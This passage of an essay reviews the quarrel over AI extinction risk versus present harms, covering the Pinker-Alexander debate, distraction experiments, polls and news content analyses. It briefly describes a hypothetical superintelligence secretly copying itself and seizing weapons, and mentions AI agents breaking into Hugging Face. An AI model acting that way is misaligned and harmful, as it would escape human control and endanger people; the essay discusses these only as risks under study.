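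An exchange between Scott Alexander and Pinker in the autumn of 2026 included most of these moves, along with some real argument. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks that AI may well cause extinction. Pinker has long thought that fear exaggerated. Swoboda and colleagues recall that in 2019 he wrote that there was a simple way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer: "don't build one". By 2026 several companies were trying to build superintelligence, and campaigners for a ban were asking for something similar to what he had advised. In his 2023 statement he described discussions of the threat as cut off from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and other sciences that might inform them, and blamed the error on a community's bad thinking habits.

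In September 2026, after reading some of Pinker's social media posts, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he regarded such debates as a spectator sport and thought that doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and recommended careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

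Alexander, who had proposed a debate, replied that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable". Pinker had written that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. He argued that any real mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one thinks of the word, and that its successors will be more intelligent still. He also listed occasions since 2019 when, by his reading, Pinker had doubted that the models would improve much. In 2022, for instance, the two had argued about models that couldn't add one trophy to two, but the next generation of models could.

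Alexander also cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which he summarised as finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any test. He argued that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy.

This is a strong answer to the claim that it makes no sense to call one mind more intelligent than another, but a weaker answer to Pinker's point about knowledge. A factor that ranks existing models doesn't show how far the ranking will extend, and a very intelligent system might still have to wait months for the results of an experiment. Alexander concedes that progress will eventually level off. He argues only that nobody has given a good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level.

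The exchange went on for two months. On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Four days later, Hollis Robbins (2026) judged the debate in Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Her narrator observed that both men think the machine is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They differ about what kind of thing it is. The narrator gave Pinker a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". The phrase has some support, since the Chinese summary gave Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction as 20%, while Robbins gave it as 25 to 30%.

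In 2023, Pinker attacked the people who took the risk seriously and the way they thought. By 2026, he was giving one of them, Alexander, his reasons at length. He also conceded errors and named the dangers he himself feared. By then it was Alexander who questioned Pinker's honour, though he also gave arguments.

### Attempts to end the quarrel

Several scholars have argued that the two communities need not oppose each other. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, made the case in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, well before the quarrel became famous. One of their reasons, which Price quotes, is path dependence, meaning that decisions people make about a technology now can restrict their later choices. For example, if a government lets its benefits office buy software that nobody can inspect, contracts and habits will form around it, and a later government will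 find it harder to insist on inspecting something much more powerful. Price concludes that a single community should study both kinds of risk, partly because money is short and narrow specialisation wastes it. These are good reasons to study the risks together, but they don't settle whether a funder with one grant left should give it to an auditor of courtroom software or to a researcher on loss of control.

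Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the two sides cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people support the same rule for different reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported a famous example from the late 1940s, when people with violently opposed ideologies drew up a common list of human rights and, according to one of them, agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

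Someone in AI ethics might support a law on reporting AI incidents to expose discrimination, while someone in AI safety might support it to catch early signs that systems are escaping control. They could agree on the law without persuading each other. Agreement becomes harder when legislators write the details, because the reasons then start to matter. SB 53, for example, covers only models that took an enormous amount of computing to train. That threshold makes sense for someone who fears superintelligence, but a cheap program that screens job applicants falls far below it.

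The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned the division itself. In a paper that first appeared in 2024, she distinguished decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system secretly copying itself across the world's computers, taking control of weapons and power stations, and defeating humanity within days. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Fake recordings might gradually destroy people's trust in the news, automated attacks might wear down hospitals and electricity networks, and job losses might drain public funds. A crisis that a healthier society would have survived could then cause permanent collapse.

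On this view, some present harms are early stages of an existential risk, so a campaigner against deepfakes may be helping to prevent a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor use the idea without accepting the usual warnings about superintelligence. Their example is chatbots that answer questions directly, so that fewer people click through to news sites and journalism declines faster. They suggest that people forget about pandemics because pandemics are rare, but overlook this kind of decay because it is slow and happens everywhere.

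The idea does have drawbacks. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction, and that definition would exclude even a permanent collapse if it left survivors. If the term covers every harm that might contribute to a collapse, it also won't help anyone set priorities, because almost any harm might contribute. Researchers would need to show which harms weaken a society's ability to recover, and how they combine.

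Some people in AI ethics may dislike the bargain for a different reason. It treats discrimination as important because of what it might lead to, whereas Whittaker and Buolamwini object to what discrimination does to people now. A defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rated as high risk has a complaint against the program whether or not such errors ever add up to a collapse.

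## Does hearing about extinction lower concern about present harms?

One version of the distraction hypothesis is about individual psychology. Someone who reads that AI might kill everybody could come to see a biased loan decision as minor. Researchers can test this by showing extinction warnings to some people and not others, then asking everyone how concerned they are about bias, misinformation and jobs.

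Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments of this kind in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They found no consistent sign that hearing about extinction distracted people from present harms, although one result pointed towards it.

### Three experiments with headlines

The two political scientists, who work at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, though people who sign up for paid surveys may still differ from the rest of the population.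 They also preregistered the studies, filing their hypotheses and plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient hypothesis after seeing the results.

Participants fell into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

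In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a particular problem. The researchers called this measure capability, but later realised that it might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. For example, a person might think deepfakes are almost certain to spread but not very harmful. In Study 2, the researchers therefore asked separately how likely an outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

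Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd, since on almost any view a catastrophe for humanity would be worse than biased decisions. Perhaps people give a high rating to anything that sounds serious.

### What the coefficients mean

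The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who read about extinction will rate present harms lower than the control group does. A coefficient here is the average difference between the two groups' ratings, so −0.42 on a scale from 1 to 10 means the readers' ratings were 0.42 points lower.

A p-value measures how easily chance could have produced such a difference. If the headlines had no effect, a p-value of 0.03 or less would still turn up about three times in a hundred. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect, but Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four such values on average. An adjusted p-value is higher than the original to allow for this.

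| What participants rated after reading about extinction | Study | Scale | Coefficient | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
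| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about extinction became more inclined to think AI capable of causing it, so the headlines had some effect. In Study 1, they also became more inclined to think AI capable of causing immediate harms, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The increase in Study 3 was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

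The result that supports the hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but it is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049 would be. Without Study 3, critics of extinction warnings could fairly cite this result. In Study 3, however, the same measure rose by 0.11. The unadjusted p-value for that rise was 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about −0.2 to 0.4. This range excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but includes small falls.

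Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The participants in Study 3 were American and rated every statement. Either difference might have affected the results. Study 2 is also hard to interpret by itself. People who read about extinction rated immediate harms as less significant but more likely, so it is unclear whether their overall concern rose or fell.

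All these effects are small. The fall of 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the rise of 0.18 on Study 1's scale from 1 to 5 are each just under 5% of the scale's range. Dismissing the evidence for distraction as trivial would therefore mean dismissing the best evidence against it too. The article's title overstates its results, which the researchers describe more carefully in the text as showing no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

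### What five headlines can't test

The control group read nothing, which is a weakness. Any news about AI might remind people of what they dislike about it, and this could raise their ratings of bias and job loss enough to hide a small distraction effect. A group that read neutral news about AI would have been a better comparison.

Rating scales also don't make people choose between worries, so a participant could give both extinction and bias a 9. The researchers collected other measures, including rankings, support for policies and whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development. But the article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact, the only things they measured in Study 3.

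Participants read five headlines in one sitting, and the researchers measured the effect immediately. Regular newspaper readers have seen such warnings for years. Repetition might gradually reduce their concern about present harms, or they might get used to the warnings and ignore them. The survey at the Harvard book talk, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, came closer to sustained exposure because the audience heard structured arguments and discussion. But it was designed to track views of existential risk, so it provides little evidence on whether concern about bias fell.

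The experiments did not study editors, legislators or funders, whose choices could also draw attention away from present harms. The experiments took place in the first half of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when most participants had probably never heard of AI agents attacking anyone. A headline about loss of control might affect people differently now that they can connect it with a real event.

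As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a formal critique, so the evidence rests largely on one research team. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the findings with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. Hoes herself made the modest claim, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

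### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have studied a similar idea for much longer. In 1997 the psychologist Elke Weber suggested that concern about the environment rises and falls because people can only worry so much, so when one worry grows, others shrink. Researchers call this the finite pool of worry. The idea gained support after the 2008 recession, when more people expressed doubt that climate change was real or serious.

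The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry within weeks. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into the country's lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

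People talked about climate change much less over the same period, though they thought it about as serious as before. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to Covid-19 and worry about it increased in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an earlier version of the research, reported the same for terrorism, which has no obvious connection with a virus. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there was limited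 evidence for a finite pool of worry.

If AI risks work the same way, both sides could be partly right. Stories about extinction might push stories about biased software out of the news, as critics fear, while readers still consider biased software a serious problem, as the Zurich experiments suggest.

However, people may eventually worry less about a harm that stops getting attention. Research by the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and others found that people considered an environmental risk more frightening, and more worth reducing, if something had just directed their attention to it (CU Boulder, 2020). A harm that stays out of the news for years might therefore come to seem less important, even if nobody argues that it is. The evidence on worry is also less one-sided than the two pandemic studies suggest. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health,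 cites some evidence that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

This research may not carry over to AI, for two reasons that point in opposite directions. Most British people had heard about climate change for decades, and Evensen and colleagues suggested that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Biased software is a newer subject, so concern about it may be easier to displace. But a virus and a warming climate are separate problems, whereas extinction and bias both come from AI. Someone frightened by one thing AI might do may become more suspicious of AI in general. The rise in concern about immediate harms in Study 1 fits that explanation.

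### A test by campaigners

If hearing about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, this may be because they find warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

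Trippenbach, Scala and their co-authors are campaigners. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others come from the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find out how to mobilise the public in favour of stricter AI policy. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail. But they did have a strategy to defend, since they argue in the same paper that campaigns should talk about everyday harms instead.

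The survey included 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, with answers weighted by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 election. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high mark, as they can on a rating scale.

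Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. They did not compare these explanations in the test. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people will listen to warnings about mass death if they can picture how it would happen.

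Three messages are a small sample for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist who left the speaker unsure what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, people chose the mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often. A better or worse sentence about extinction might have changed that theme's score too. The scores are also relative, so existential risk could come last even if many people found every message persuasive. And people who call a message compelling may not act on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue, and often felt that retraining was up to them.

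If campaigners follow this advice, people who fear extinction will spend their money publicising job losses and harm to children. Concern about extinction would then draw attention to those two harms. It would do much less to raise concern about bias, because the test had no theme on discrimination. The nearest theme, inequality, scored poorly except among people aged 25 to 34, who responded to it more strongly than to the other themes.

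### What the public worries about most

The campaigners did their research before the summer of 2026, when the news widely covered AI agents and warnings from company executives. Several organisations polled Americans about extinction that September.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. The research firm Public First offered a range of answers instead when it polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to 63%, the figure that the Townhall columnist later cited, or 37% without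 the people who chose "moderate".

Public First asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reported that between 55% and 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. Ordinary people can now admit to worrying about extinction, but a public poll can't show that journalists or legislators take it equally seriously.

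Few polls make people choose between risks. When Quinnipiac did so in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Neither question separates present harms from existential risk, since a person who uses AI to harm others might be committing fraud or building a biological weapon. But both show that the public did not focus only on rogue AI, even in a month when the news covered it heavily.

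Quinnipiac also asked the same question before and after the events of the summer, which provides a rough test of distraction outside the laboratory. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*), up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay, the figure was 53%, a change well within the margin of error. If the warnings about extinction had made people care less about everyday harms, it should probably have fallen further. But the March and September polls can't rule out that the warnings stopped it from rising.

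Concern about jobs grew over the same years in which extinction gained legitimacy as a public concern. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of adults surveyed in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier. In the same poll, nearly two-thirds thought AI would make education worse, and 65% opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

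The wording of broader questions also matters. In Pew's June survey, 52% of respondents said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compared five surveys and found that many people take a middle answer if they are offered one, which leaves fewer to give a positive answer. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, so that result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording.

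People who worry about AI may still give it low political priority, as in the Gallup polls that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. Asked about AI itself, 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A dramatic present harm seems to have prompted more people to search for regulation than predictions of extinction did.

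Polls differ on how far fear of extinction follows party lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap on AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. The politicisation that Critch and Krueger feared in 2020 may have begun, but the strongest fear was equally common on both sides in the Public First poll, where 17% of each thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

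YouGov's two sets of figures also provide some evidence against the distraction hypothesis. If fear of extinction used up people's capacity to worry about AI, the political side whose fear had grown most should have become less worried about the other risks. But that side was more likely to call AI's risks very serious. This evidence is weak because liberals and Democrats are not quite the same people, and the question about AI's risks in general may have made them think of extinction.

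### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials decide what governments do about AI, but researchers have surveyed them much less often than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in the spring of 2022 and another 504 between 9 May and 20 June 2023. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released, the pause letter was published and Hinton left Google. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out during the second survey.

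Across both surveys, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation, 64% weaker data security and 59% more political polarisation. 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely, 53% thought it would weaken American democracy, and 48% expected fewer local jobs. Extinction was not among the 17 effects in the questionnaire, so the results can't show how many officials feared it.

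Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in what local officials expected AI to do between the two survey years, when extinction reached the headlines. Support for regulating AI grew, especially among Republicans, a majority of whom were in favour by 2023. These results do not fit the idea that warnings of catastrophe quickly distract officials from nearer harms. But the two surveys sampled different people, each official saw only some of the questions, and a modest change could have gone undetected. Local officials are also less likely than national ones to have followed the argument about superintelligence, and 57% thought their own governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

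Asked about AI's effect on bias and discrimination in their communities, 21% of the officials said they didn't know and 28% chose the neutral answer. Even so, 52% thought the country would benefit from compulsory bias audits of software used in employment decisions, and 55% favoured stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions. Democratic officials supported both measures more than Republican officials did, although the two groups differed much less about AI's likely effects.

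## Which AI risks do the news media report?

Few people have encountered a rogue AI agent or know whether a program has treated them unfairly, so most people learn about these risks from the news. Some critics say that reporters repeat the industry's promises. Others say that coverage is relentlessly negative and too focused on "killer robots", a complaint that several computer scientists and technologists made in private conversations described by Nieman Lab. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls such negative coverage the "AI panic".

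Researchers have tested these complaints by counting how often the news reports different AI risks. The counts span 2021 to late 2024 and suggest that extinction was a minor subject of AI news over the period as a whole, well behind jobs, misuse and discrimination. Its share of coverage varies a good deal with the counting method.

### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers choose a set of texts, define what to count, and have people or software apply the definitions to every text in the same way.

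The choice of articles affects what a study finds. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) took articles from the websites of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They kept an article only if a news database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph discussed it, which left 208 articles. This rule keeps out irrelevant stories, but it would also exclude a long report on policing that first mentioned a faulty face-recognition program in its tenth paragraph. Keyword searches find such passages, along with many trivial ones, but they often miss newspapers that charge for access because the researchers' software can't download the articles.

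An article can mention several risks, so the categories' shares usually add up to more than 100%. Broad categories also tend to have larger shares than narrow ones. A category that covers everything AI might do to the economy, elections and journalism will almost certainly be larger than one that covers only extinction.

Two people can put the same article in different categories, so researchers have coders categorize some of the texts independently and compare the results. The percentage of articles on which coders agree is misleading for rare subjects. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and each lists ten that mention extinction, but only five articles are on both lists. They also agree that 85 articles don't mention it, so they agree 90% of the time, although each rejected half of what the other found. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for matches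 expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guesswork, and in this example it would be about 0.45. Vicsek and colleagues' three coders, all graduate students, generally scored above 0.80.

Researchers now often use a language model to label tens of thousands of articles, then check a sample of its labels against human judgements. Recall is the share of relevant texts that the model finds, and precision is the share of the texts it picks out that are relevant. The total can be about right even when many individual labels are wrong, if the number of articles the model misses is close to the number it wrongly includes. For example, if a model with 70% recall and 65% precision labels 7% of articles as reporting a risk, the true figure is 6.5%.

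### Before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues studied articles published from 1 July 2021 to 30 June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT's release. The three newspapers' coverage of AI had peaked in 2019 and then declined. Benefits were more prominent than drawbacks in 46% of the articles, and drawbacks were more prominent in 37%.

That modest lead depends on the *Wall Street Journal*, which published 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits in 58% of them and costs in 27%. Costs led by 50% to 29% in the *Washington Post* and by 43% to 38% in the *New York Times*. If each newspaper had counted equally, the totals would have been about 42% for benefits and 40% for costs. The tone also varied with whom reporters quoted.

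The articles mentioned these costs most often:

| Type of cost | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Shortcomings of AI | 53% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% |
| Bias, marginalisation and inequality | 25% |
| Surveillance or privacy | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% |
| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% |
| Unforeseen risks, or AI as a "run-away train" | 9% |

The most common complaint was that AI didn't work very well. For example, the *New York Times* described IBM's Watson, once a symbol of the technology's promise, as a lesson in hype and hubris. More articles expressed disappointment with AI than made grandiose promises for it, though most did neither. Nine in ten of all the articles focused on the present.

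Only a few articles in these newspapers mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the idea had little acceptance. Some articles in the "run-away train" category may have been about loss of control, so 9% is a rough upper limit for such worries. A writer in the *Washington Post* suggested that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

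A quarter of the articles mentioned bias, which suggests that it was an ordinary subject for technology reporters by then. Only five of the 208 articles raised mass unemployment, which had been a prominent fear in the 2010s. A concern can evidently drop out of the news even if nobody has refuted it and coverage of extinction hasn't crowded it out.

Earlier news coverage of AI was also positive overall, according to most of the studies reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), though it became slightly more negative over time. Reporters raised dangers including bias, job losses, loss of control and war. Most of the studies relied on prestigious newspapers, above all the *New York Times*, so they are weaker evidence of what the wider public was reading.

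### The year around the launch

To study news that reaches this wider public, Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, Fox News and the *Times of India*. They compared the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the six months after, and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 to 842. They describe this as a tenfold increase in the abstract, but the figures in the body of the paper show a little over a sixfold increase.

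The researchers then used software to label the kinds of situation described in the 49,120 sentences about AI. For example, it labelled a sentence about artists "warning against using AI-generated images" as a warning, with the artists as the speakers. Nineteen of the labels concerned danger, including being at risk, theft, weapons and catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

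The share of articles with danger language rose by only seven percentage points, but there were so many more articles that the 18 sites went from about 50 with such language a month to nearly 380. Someone who read general news would therefore have come across the dangers of AI more than seven times as often, even though the tone of AI news became only somewhat darker.

Part of the seven-point increase may come from how Ryazanov and colleagues measured it. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times afterwards, and an article with more sentences about AI has more chances to include a danger label. Measuring danger labels as a share of all the labels that the software assigned avoids this problem. That share rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, so the language did become more alarmed. The share of labels for warnings roughly tripled.

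The software couldn't distinguish dangers AI caused from dangers it prevented, since a sentence about a program that catches fraudsters also contains words about crime. Two researchers therefore read 200 danger sentences from each half of the year. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. They agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences. This is the best evidence that the tone changed, though 400 sentences are a small sample and the two researchers presumably knew what the study was about.

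Much of the change came from specific kinds of misuse, such as more convincing email fraud and cheating in school exams. The share of danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. "The risks of AI" might mean extinction, unemployment or nothing in particular, so this increase doesn't show that the news media began reporting extinction risk. References to artificial general intelligence are a more precise sign, and they appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before the launch (15 articles) and after it (100 articles).

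The collection ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes the first reactions to the pause letter and to Hinton's departure from Google. It includes almost none of the coverage of the one-sentence statement on extinction, published on 30 May.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) studied the same twelve months using only headlines, 1,682 of them, from one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Headlines about AI increased from 273 to 1,409. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout, although the balance became less positive after ChatGPT appeared. "Relentlessly negative" is therefore a poor description of these headlines, even in the months when alarm was growing.

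Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety", the impression that AI is an alien force outside human control. A headline scored higher if, for example, it made AI the subject of a verb, used the future tense, asked a question or left out the names of real people and places. After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by 61% in regional newspapers and fell by 7% in national newspapers. The researchers suggest that some regional newspapers began covering a fashionable subject without reporters who understood it.

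The 61% increase in anxiety across the five regional newspapers is probably exaggerated, because the mix of newspapers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, which had the calmest headlines of all ten newspapers, published 79 AI headlines before the launch, or about three-quarters of the regional total implied by the study's growth figures. Its share then fell to about a third because newspapers with more anxious headlines, such as the *Manchester Evening News*, began covering AI regularly. That change would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed its style. Headlines did become more anxious at all five, but the study gives increases for only four of them, and these range from 16% to 59%, all below the group figure.

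The index began to fall in March 2023, just as warnings of catastrophe were becoming more common, which suggests that it measures how editors write headlines more than which risks they cover. One of its components recorded whether a headline mentioned a danger, but a single question covered AI that might "discriminate, kill, disinform, steal", so it didn't separate present harms from deadly ones. Headlines also don't always show which risk an article covers. The *New York Times* headline "Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?" might introduce an article on extinction, copyright or the power of a few companies.

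According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. They found that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and that reporters presented AI as unavoidable while leaving open where it would lead. Magalhães thought this served large technology companies even when the articles were critical. If he is right, a count of positive and negative articles will miss this effect. The comparisons with nuclear weapons show that extinction had entered serious newspapers on three continents by September 2023, but not that it pushed out other risks.

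### Twenty-seven countries

The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covers January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the summer of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) began with more than 1.2 million web addresses and kept only those from national news outlets with a known political leaning. They could download only about a quarter of these articles, 42,853 from 27 countries, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. They then used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI, summarise the effects and sort them into categories.

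The first column of percentages below comes from the study. The second is calculated from the study's totals and shows the same articles as a share of all 42,853.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a negative effect | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, manipulated elections, weaker journalism | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
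| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Images of child abuse, harassment | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% | 0.7% |
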